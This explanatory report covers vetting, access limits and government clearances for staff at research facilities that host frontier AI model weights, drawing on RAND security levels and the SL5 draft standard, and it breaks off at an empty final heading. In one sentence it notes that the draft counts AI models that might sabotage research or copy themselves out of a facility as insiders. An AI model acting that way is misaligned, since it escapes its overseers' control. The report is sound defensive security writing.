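# Vetting staff and managing insider risk at research facilities that host AI model weights

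## Who can reach model weights at a research facility

Personnel security is the checks and rules an organisation uses to decide whom to trust with access to something valuable, and to limit the damage if it trusts the wrong person. Governments have used such programmes to protect nuclear material and classified documents for decades. The weights of advanced AI models are a newer thing to protect, and since 2025 at least one set has been stored on a government laboratory's computer as well as by the company that trained the model.

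Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until an AI model does its task well. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Frontier weights are the unpublished weights of the most capable models. A hosting facility is a national laboratory, university or other research computing centre that stores and runs weights belonging to someone else. Its insiders are all the people with authorised access to the facility, its systems or its data, including employees, students, visitors and contractors. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct to decide what access to grant.

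### What a thief gets from one copy

Most people use a frontier model through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or fix a fault overnight. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

The copy is also cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already holds the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and computing power to run it. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These figures are old now, but the ratio between them is what matters for security.

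A developer cannot recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

The size of frontier model weights probably protects them less at a research computing centre than at other sites. The weights run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But research computing centres routinely move datasets of that size, so another large transfer will not stand out unless someone has set up the network to flag it. A terabyte crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

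### Why weights leave the developer

A developer needs a good reason to let weights out of its own data centres. The strongest is that the model has to work on data that cannot be moved. American nuclear weapons data, for example, is kept on closed networks, so a model must be installed there to use it. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, adds that companies have their own motive, because they are running short of good training data, while the laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce new data by simulation. Congress has provided the Department of Energy with $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry.

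A university might host weights because its researchers study a model's internal workings or retrain it for a scientific task. This work requires direct access to the weights, which a chat window does not provide.

CSIS also warns that unreleased weights are a high-value target, and that attackers have more reason to go after less secure partners as the laboratories harden their systems. It cites hackers linked to the Chinese state who used stolen keys and cloud accounts to harvest data. None of its examples is a theft of frontier weights from a laboratory, so the argument rests on attackers' incentives, but it is still a fair warning for a university that plans to join such a partnership.

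### Venado and the Genesis Mission

The best-documented hosting arrangement is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) describes a plan to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the model, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety in the nuclear security work.

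In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after a visit in January 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which was by then on a classified network. Vox dates Venado's move to that network to August, but the laboratory dates it to earlier in the year. It is unclear whether a newer model has since replaced o3, which is no longer near the frontier.

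The list of organisations involved with Venado matters to a security planner. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the machine around Nvidia's chips, OpenAI supplied the model, and scientists at three laboratories use it. Six organisations therefore have some business at the machine, not counting the people who guard it and keep it cool.

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that widened the group of people who could reach model weights. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) sets up a national programme to speed up science with AI. It requires the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform from laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud services, and to draw up standard model-sharing agreements with outside partners. The Secretary must also ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users, but the order gives no criteria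 for meeting them. It also provides for fellows, interns and apprentices, including students, to work at the laboratories with access to the platform.

Partners quickly joined the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among them. OpenAI also signed a separate memorandum with the department in December 2025 to explore further joint work, according to its *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). By October 2026, eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first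 year.

Little of this is evidence of hosting. A computing credit normally buys time on a company's own machines, and the weights stay there. DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) describes the department's plan for a family of science models, but their weights will be published, so nobody would need to steal them. Los Alamos will also get two more machines suited to AI, Mission and Vision. Vox reported that they would arrive in the summer of 2026, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). One of the two is for less classified science, so more people may have a claim to use it. There appears to be no public example yet of a university centre that holds a company's frontier weights.

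### Copying, changing, touching, asking

"Access to the model" can mean several different powers, and a vetting programme that treats them as the same will focus on the wrong people. A careful centre stores the weights in encrypted files. When the service starts, software fetches a key, decrypts the files and loads the weights into the processors' memory. Users then send questions through an interface and get text back, but the weights never pass through that interface.

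Anyone who can read the decrypted files, or the memory of the machines that run them, can copy the weights. Someone who controls the serving software or the keys has less direct access but can do as much harm by switching off a log, adding a hidden export or issuing a key to the wrong program. People who can touch the hardware may be able to pull a drive, plug in a device or use a maintenance port without a normal login. A person who can only query the model does not obtain the weights, but can misuse its answers or collect enough of them to train an imitation (RAND's study covers such mimicry alongside theft).

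Keating's visit to Los Alamos shows that a person can have physical access to a machine without permission to query the model it runs. The reporter stood in the machine room and looked at Venado's cabinets, but officials would not allow any questions to the model. A physicist at Livermore, in California, can query the model all day from a desk but has no physical access to the machine.

### An example centre, role by role

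Later calculations use an invented example, a university computing centre that has 400 insiders and hosts frontier weights for a developer. The table lists typical powers, assuming the centre encrypts its storage and gives most researchers only a query interface.

| Role | People | Copy weights | Change code or keys | Touch hardware | Query the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and storage administrators | 24 | Yes | Code, yes | Usually | Yes |
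| Security and key-custody staff | 6 | Only with access to the stored files | Keys, yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Facility technicians and guards | 30 | Not directly | No | Yes | No |
| Contractor engineers | 40 | If they hold administrator logins | Firmware and system software | Yes | Rarely |
| Research staff | 120 | If they work on the weights themselves | If they write serving code | No | Yes |
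| Graduate students | 180 | If they work on the weights themselves | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Visitors | Outside the 400 | No | No | Under escort | With a guest account |

Administrators are the obvious worry because their accounts can usually read whatever the machines can read, and often the logs that would record a theft. If administrators can see only encrypted files, and the keys are held by a custodian who cannot reach the storage, neither has everything needed to steal the weights alone. That protection fails if one person does both jobs, or if administrators can read the memory of a running machine, where the weights are already decrypted.

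Technicians and guards may be alone with the hardware at night, though people rarely think of them as computing staff. RAND gives two cases as reasons to count them. Thieves who took the financial details of 110 million customers of the retailer Target got into its network through the heating and cooling system. According to a press account that RAND cites, the attackers behind the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device.

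Contractor engineers bring habits from another employer, and some have a password for remote support. An attacker may not need the engineer's cooperation to use that password. Hackers from China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background forms of tens of millions of people.

Whether the centre's 300 researchers can copy the weights depends almost entirely on how it sets up its file permissions. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, and that researchers can instead work through an interface built to resist copying. If the centre follows that advice, the people who can copy the weights are chiefly its 24 administrators, plus any contractors and researchers with special permission. If it lets every research account read the weights, as it would an ordinary shared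 dataset, 324 people can copy them, not counting contractors.

Graduate students have the same technical privileges as senior colleagues with the same kind of account, but some arrive and others leave each year, and old accounts can stay active after their owners have gone. Escorts can watch visitors in the machine room, but online access is harder to manage because a guest account may keep working after the visit ends. Some visitors also arrive with the approval of senior leaders. RAND describes investors or donors who gain leverage over an organisation and then press for a collaboration that gives a partner legitimate access.

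### How an insider comes to help a thief

Some insiders sell what they have access to. RAND's examples include two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 over military information sent to China in exchange for bribes. Others act for a cause. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, an American intelligence official, by appealing to her opposition to US policy in Central America. People with neither motive can still be coerced by threats of violence or prison, against themselves or their relatives. An adversary can also create grounds for blackmail by asking for one small improper favour, such as a copy of a single file, and then threatening to report it unless the person does more.

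In what RAND calls candidate placement, an intelligence service trains someone to be a strong applicant for sensitive posts before they apply. This is expensive, but many organisations select on similar criteria, so an agent prepared for one will often suit another. A doctoral programme that selects on grades and publications would be no harder to infiltrate this way.

Some insiders do not know whom they are helping. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to be somebody else and fit the story to the listener, so a loyal employee may not realize there is anything to refuse or report. For example, the spy might claim to want to slow AI down when approaching an employee who thinks it is moving too fast, or talk about transparency to one who wants more openness. The approach often takes the form of a business or academic proposal, made at a conference or online, and universities receive such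 proposals every week. A person deceived in this way could answer every question in a background interview truthfully and pass.

Careless insiders create risk by accident, such as when they leave a password in shared code or set a folder to public. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people without malice.

RAND based this account on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, two of whom were insider-threat specialists. The cases are good evidence that the methods exist, but they don't show how often each is used. Most come from intelligence services, armed forces and companies, so the mix of methods at a university could be quite different.

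### Vetting, access limits and monitoring

Vetting lowers the chance that someone who gets access is already an agent or open to a bribe, but it can do little about a deception or a mistake two years later. Access limits work whatever a person's motives. With a query-only interface, the example centre prevents most of its 300 researchers from copying the weights, without having to vet them. Monitoring covers what the other two miss, including people who change after they are hired, but it has to interrupt the copying itself, because an alert that comes after the weights have left the network is too late to get them back.

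## What AI security standards ask of staff at each threat level

How much vetting a facility needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. A reference check may turn away someone with a record of theft, but a foreign intelligence service can supply a candidate with excellent references. Under published AI security standards, a planner therefore starts by identifying the most capable attacker the facility intends to withstand. The planner then finds the security level with the same number and looks up the measures for that level and every level below it.

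The scale comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, and later standards have kept it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe the protection a system needs against each class. The table condenses the definitions, which RAND reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026).

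| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
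| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

### Choosing an attacker

Insiders first appear in OC3. RAND grouped them with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, although the defences differ. An OC3 insider, such as a senior researcher with a grievance, has few resources but a lot of access. An employee whom a foreign agency has recruited or planted can draw on the agency's money and skills, so the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5. A facility that meets SL3 has prepared for insiders with a grievance but may still be unprepared for those working for a foreign agency.

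For frontier weights, the costs suggest planning against at least OC4. An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, about a twentieth of the training cost RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, and the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. They can also try the same target repeatedly, and RAND warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation and that many attempts raise the overall odds. If an agency had a one-in-ten chance of recruiting a useful insider on each attempt, five independent attempts would give it a 41% chance of recruiting at least one.

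The argument is weaker for older models, because a model that free ones have overtaken is worth little to a thief. A facility could reasonably lower its security target as the weights age.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their security levels as what an organisation would probably need if it wants to protect something against a given attacker. RAND does not choose that attacker for anyone. The developer will usually have a view, since it owns the weights, and the hosting agreement is the natural place to name the attacker.

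### Staff measures in RAND's levels for weights

RAND wrote its benchmarks for AI companies, but they also cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

At SL1, new staff get basic security training. At SL2, everyone repeats the training periodically and learns how configuration errors expose data. The organisation also installs monitoring software for network access and runs drills to find and teach people who ignore the rules. Guards control entry to the data centre, and visitors have restricted access.

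These measures mostly deal with carelessness. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A facility that advertises SL2 is therefore not claiming to be protected against dishonest staff.

SL3 adds an insider threat programme, a way for staff to report security risks, and tests in which hired attackers pose as insiders. The organisation also tells employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, which may deter some of them. But RAND relies at least as much on limiting access, through the copy-resistant interface already described, fewer people authorised to reach the weights, and approval by more than one person for sensitive access. Its overview of SL1 to SL3 does not name background checks, though an insider threat programme could include them.

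At SL4, RAND adds heavier guarding, meticulous logs of all physical access and a ban on devices near the equipment that holds the weights.

### When the secret is in someone's head

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. An employee can memorize an insight and leave the building with it, so their report covers people in more detail. Its insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five attackers, and each includes the measures for weights at the same level. The table lists the main staff measures that the upper four levels add.

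| Level | Added staff measures |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Security awareness training, a set procedure for people who leave, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour by users |
| ISL4 | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, review of publications, remote work only from approved places, screening on the way out |
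| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

Vetting begins at ISL3, with the screening of new hires, and reaches the standard of a government clearance at ISL5. The measures at ISL4 mostly concern how staff behave after they are hired. During compulsory holidays, for example, somebody else does the absent person's work and may notice irregularities.

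Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider planted employees difficult to detect, and call the clearances at ISL5 a more direct but still imperfect defence. At ISL4 they rely on compartments, so that a spy who gets through vetting learns about only one area of research. Compartments work less well for weights, which a thief can copy whole. The nearest equivalent is to have different people control the keys and the stored files.

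A university would struggle to impose much of ISL4 because academics travel to conferences and publish their results, and promotion often depends on both. However, a host may not need the same level for insights as for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That could suit a centre that runs a model but has never seen the developer's training methods. It would be less suitable where researchers study the model's internals, since access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

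### The SL5 Standard's five tiers

RAND's levels give little guidance on how to sort an organisation's staff. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, has tried to provide it. The task force brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and former officials, and it wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach that level.

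The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and adds requirements to an existing American government catalogue of security controls. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to protected models and critical systems. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The organisation reviews each position's level every year and whenever the position's duties or access change significantly.

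| Tier | Vetting | Obligations that come in |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with checks that deepen by tier | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, with checks that deepen by tier | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Notice of travel, acknowledgement of dual authorization |
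| SenL-5 | Disclosure form, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone completes the disclosure form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86" after the long questionnaire the US government uses for national security positions. The private version covers similar topics, but the employer can check the answers only against sources a private organisation may lawfully use.

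After the initial vetting, the organisation screens people again every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens by tier to 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive role or a warning from monitoring also triggers a new check. Rescreening is a heavy load even at the lowest tier. The example centre of 400 insiders would rescreen about 267 people a year if everyone were in SenL-1, and about 369 at the SenL-5 interval.

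The strictest rule covers physical access to a "Red Zone", Thiergart and colleagues' term for a hardened area where people can store, process or reach protected information. Only someone with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers and SenL-4 staff, must be escorted continuously by someone who holds SenL-5. At least one SenL-5 custodian must also take part in the dual authorisation of any operation on the weights.

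These rules also apply beyond the machine room. Any computer with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, so a researcher who uses one needs SenL-5 or an escort, just as a technician does. If a centre needed its machine room staffed around the clock, keeping two people there for 168 hours a week would take 336 hours of work. That is more than eight full-time staff before holidays and illness, and all of them would need SenL-5. A centre could avoid that staffing by leaving the machine room empty except for planned maintenance, but the rules would still apply wherever its researchers access protected information.

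The draft leaves the full tier definitions to a separate Sensitivity Levels Framework, dated November 2025, along with the criteria for adjudication, which is the decision whether an investigation's findings allow access. A facility would need the framework to assign anyone a tier. It would also need it to let new staff start work before their vetting is finished, because the framework sets the extra controls for that period.

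### Government vetting or private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but the first open question in the draft is whether private vetting can be sufficient for SL5. They suggest that organisations may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also cite the limits of private vetting as a reason to require two people for critical operations.

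The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working text of the same control, sets out two routes for this. In the first, the government investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers, and reinvestigates when its own rules require it. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but the government has to agree to take part and may need new legal authority. In the second, a company applies the SenL tiers itself. The company can start without the government, though the task force thinks this route would benefit greatly from government information.

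That information matters most for planted candidates. An employer can search court records, confirm a degree and call a referee, but it cannot normally ask an intelligence service whether the service already knows of the applicant or referee. A well-prepared agent may have a real degree and no criminal record, and so could pass all of the employer's checks.

The choice also depends on the kind of facility. A national laboratory is already partly on the first route, because it has cleared staff and a government department behind it. A university usually is not, and its administrators can get clearances only if a government agency sponsors them. Private vetting is therefore the realistic starting point for most university centres.

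Universities would also face two problems that the draft leaves unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what counts as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens, a group that includes many graduate students and researchers. They also question how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American AI laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. Their argument concerns companies, but it applies at least as strongly to universities, which could lose much of their research staff under a citizens-only rule.

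### What the US government has offered

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to do so.

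These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises, but they do not create a right to government vetting. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes the effort as voluntary, and the memorandum itself creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. It is also unclear whether a university, especially a state university, counts as a private-sector company.

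Two other parts of the memorandum could matter more to a national laboratory. Section 5(e) orders a joint strategy, with guidance that sets baseline AI security practices for agencies that do national security work. If those practices cover staff, laboratories with classified systems may have to follow them. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, unless the government knows and approves. Agencies could do this by running the model on government machines. More weights would then be held outside their developers' facilities, and more laboratory staff would need vetting.

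Section 4(c) does not supply the vetting criteria that the Genesis Mission order left out. Policy is still changing, and the White House unveiled another executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026. A facility that wants help with vetting should ask the Department of Energy what it can provide now, and for which roles, before building a programme around the offer.

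### What developers do about their own insiders

There is evidence that developers are taking insiders more seriously, but this does not mean that they have solved the staff problem and can simply pass their rules on to hosts. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work (finding and stopping spies) in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. AI companies are paying former intelligence officers as much as $500,000 for this work, which few university computing centres could match. A centre may do better to ask for help from the developer's team as a condition of hosting.

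The hiring also suggests how much was missing. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter limits on what employees can access. A microphone can record conversations but cannot copy weights, so the case bears more directly on protecting insights than on protecting weights. But it shows that someone could get a device into a sensitive room at a leading developer.

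Developers also publish safety policies that tie a model's abilities to the protection it should have. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies often defined their levels by the attackers the company meant to stop, but had not yet set out concrete security measures. A host should check which insiders the developer's current policy covers. "Insider" could mean a lone administrator, a contractor with a remote login or an employee working for a foreign state, and a company might promise to stop the first but not the last. If the policy leaves a group out, the host and developer need to specify in the hosting agreement who carries that risk.

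### Disagreements and missing tests

The standards differ on who needs a background check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce new-hire screening at level 3, while Thiergart and colleagues, in the SL5 draft, want a disclosure form from everyone, including staff in the lowest tier. The difference comes partly from their aims, since the SL5 draft describes an organisation already trying to resist the most capable states. A university that copied the draft's lowest tier without the rest of the system would collect a lot of personal information for little extra protection.

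At the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for government-cleared staff or an equivalent process. Thiergart and colleagues use SenL-5 in place of a clearance but leave open whether it is good enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' insight levels go as far as travel restrictions and on-site housing, whereas Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft asks staff at SenL-4 and above to give notice of travel. The SL5 draft's lighter rules seem the better fit for a host that mainly needs to stop people copying files.

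There is some disagreement about what counts as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues include AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the facility. Staff vetting cannot address this threat, and their first draft has no measures specific to it.

The larger weakness is that all these standards rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND had real cases to support most of the theft methods it lists, but it assigned defences to levels largely by consulting experts. Those experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they agreed much less about whether attacks by the most capable states were feasible, and their views on human intelligence methods varied widely. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

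The 2026 insight levels draw on a workshop with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could reduce it, and the researchers turned the answers into scores. This is a sensible way to organise opinion, but it does not measure how many dishonest employees a given level of vetting would catch. The SL5 draft came from about nine months of workshops and research, and the task force still describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research. The draft's 18-month and 13-month intervals are therefore best treated as proposals.

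Agreement among the three documents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two RAND researchers worked on both of its reports, and the SL5 group adopted RAND's scale. Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, security specialists whom RAND thanked in 2024, also appear in the SL5 draft's acknowledgements. If this fairly small circle has misjudged how well vetting works, all three documents could contain the same mistake.

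## Department of Energy Q and L clearances

The government clearances that the SL5 draft is meant to approximate are called Q and L at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and Q is the higher. The government grants them for access to classified matter and nuclear material. A commercial model is normally neither, so a hosting facility cannot simply obtain these clearances for the staff who look after model weights.

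Q and L clearances are officially "access authorizations", which means that the Department of Energy has judged a person eligible for access. To see a particular file, the person also needs a work reason, known as need-to-know, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The department's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order it amended in October 2024, sets out how to request and grant a clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), usually known as Part 710, governs disputed cases. In August 2026 the department folded eight other security orders into one, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), but left *Personnel Security* and Part 710 in force. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, still has the personnel security order in its contract.

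### What each clearance opens

Q and L clearances cover access to two kinds of classified information. Restricted Data is information about nuclear weapons and about making and using the material that goes into them. National Security Information is everything else the government classifies, such as military plans. The clearances also cover access to special nuclear material, which is plutonium and enriched uranium. The department sorts this material into categories by its amount and how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and Category I is the most dangerous.

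| | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest ordinary clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
| Restricted Data | Confidential only | All levels |
| National Security Information | Up to Secret | Up to Top Secret |
| Special nuclear material | Categories II and III | Category I, and smaller amounts that a thief could combine to reach it |
| Investigation | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
| Sources | Government, police and credit files, with written inquiries | The same files in more depth, local court records and interviews |
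| Years covered | Usually about five | Usually ten |
| Interview with the applicant | Only if something needs explaining | Yes |
| Interviews with neighbours and colleagues | Not normally | Yes |

The lower half of the table follows the government-wide investigative standards, which the department applies to its own clearances. These standards are due to change from five tiers to three. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, still sells investigations in five tiers for the 2027 fiscal year but already offers a three-tier version to agencies that want to switch early.

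Someone with an ordinary Secret clearance can normally convert it to an L, but an L does not cover Secret Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this data requires a Q because it is more sensitive than other material at the same level. An administrator who can read everything on a computer that holds Secret weapons data therefore needs a Q, even if the model on the same machine is an ordinary commercial product.

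### From request to decision

A person needs an employer's sponsorship to apply for a clearance. At most national laboratories, the employer is a contractor that runs the site. The employer's request must describe the job, the classified matter involved and how often the person will need it. The Department of Energy rejects general statements that a job requires a clearance. Its example of a good justification is a computer engineer who needs plans classified as Secret for a tritium recovery plant.

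An employer may not request a clearance to avoid escorting someone, to keep a reserve of cleared staff or to prepare for unspecified future classified work. It also may not use the process to find out whether a person is fit to employ. A laboratory therefore cannot send its administrators through a federal investigation just to get a better background check.

The applicant must be a US citizen aged 18 or over. A narrow exception, the Limited Access Authorization, covers a foreign citizen with rare skills that the department urgently needs and cannot find in a cleared American. The authorization requires a Top Secret-level investigation but excludes Restricted Data and Top Secret information, so its holder could not administer a machine that stores weapons data.

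The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, the questionnaire that the SL5 draft's "Private SF-86" copies. It covers homes, jobs and education over the past ten years, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drugs and arrests. The applicant also gives fingerprints and takes a drug test no more than 90 days before signing the form. Trained staff at the employer check that the answers are complete, and a federal employee approves the form before it goes to the investigators.

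Investigators collect information and send a report to a departmental personnel security office, where a trained federal employee decides the case. If neither the report nor any other information the office holds raises a concern under the national guidelines, the office must decide in the applicant's favour. This rule protects applicants from being rejected on an official's hunch, but it also means that a planted candidate with a spotless record passes.

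If a concern arises, the office can send the applicant written questions, hold a recorded interview, ask for a financial statement, order a mental health evaluation or consult counterintelligence staff. Many cases should end there, once the applicant has satisfactorily explained an old debt or arrest.

#### Starting before the investigation ends

The department can grant interim access while an investigation is under way if waiting would seriously delay an important project and no cleared person can do the work. An interim L requires a clean questionnaire, proof of citizenship and an FBI fingerprint check. An interim Q also requires an FBI name check and a search of the national crime database.

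A person can hold an interim Q clearance before investigators have spoken to a neighbour or a former boss. The department can cancel the access at any time, and the holder has no right of appeal. Being able to cancel access may be enough when the person reads a few documents under supervision, but it is inadequate for model weights, because cancelling an administrator's access does not recover a copy made the week before. A facility would do better to keep interim holders away from decrypted files until the full investigation is finished.

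Hiring someone who already has a clearance is usually the better way to save time. The department must normally accept another agency's investigation and decision at the same level, and has five working days to do so.

#### Denial and appeal

If questioning does not resolve the concern, the case moves to the formal procedure in Part 710. The department sends the applicant a letter setting out the information against them in as much detail as security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to request a hearing. If they do not, a senior federal manager decides the case using the existing file.

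An administrative judge, who is a department lawyer with a Q clearance, conducts the hearing. The applicant can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the department's witnesses, but the judge may accept some evidence from confidential informants or classified records that the applicant cannot fully test. The judge is not allowed to consider how much the applicant's absence would hurt the programme. An applicant who loses has 30 days to appeal to a panel.

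The time limits in the Code of Federal Regulations add up to about 205 days between the security office's referral of a case and the applicant's notice of the judge's decision, excluding the wait for a transcript, any extensions and the appeal. Someone who already has a clearance can lose access much sooner, because the manager has two working days to act on a recommendation to suspend the clearance. The person then has no access to classified matter, or to security areas that require a clearance, until the case is over. A university that vets its own weights custodians could sensibly do the same, cutting off access first and holding the hearing afterwards.

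### An applicant with debts and relatives abroad

Adjudicators use the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each one describes a concern and the facts that can raise or ease it.

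Linh Tran, a hypothetical storage administrator, needs a Q clearance to work on a classified computer. She became a US citizen at 19. She owes $38,000, mostly for her husband's hospital treatment, and two of the accounts are with debt collectors. She sends $300 a month to her parents in Vietnam, where her brother works for a state-owned telephone company.

The debts come under finances, which matter because a person short of money may be tempted to sell something and because unpaid bills can be a sign of poor judgement. A family illness is outside her control, which helps her as long as she dealt with the bills responsibly. The concern is much smaller if she agreed a repayment plan 14 months ago and has kept to it, and larger if she ignored the letters for three years and took out another card for holidays.

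The adjudicator considers her family under the foreign influence guideline and has to judge whether a foreign government could put pressure on her through them. That depends on the country, her brother's job and how close they are. His employer makes her case harder, though her husband, house and fifteen-year career in the United States help it. If she had kept Vietnamese citizenship, the Department of Energy would record it but would not treat dual citizenship alone as a warning sign.

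The adjudicator also has to consider her debt and her brother together, since someone could offer her money through her brother and the debt could give her a reason to accept it. The factors to weigh under Part 710 include the potential for pressure and coercion, how recent and serious the conduct was, and whether it is likely to happen again.

She would have a good chance if she disclosed everything and was keeping to a repayment plan. Leaving the collection accounts off her form could easily do more damage than the debts, because it would be a deliberate lie. The guidelines contain no points system, so two careful adjudicators could disagree about her. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must resolve any remaining doubt "in favor of the national security".

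The thirteen guidelines cover debt, foreign pressure and past misuse of computers, which are all relevant to protecting model weights. But none covers whether Tran thinks powerful AI models should be public, so a sincere believer in open models could pass with no concerns.

### Price, waiting time and numbers

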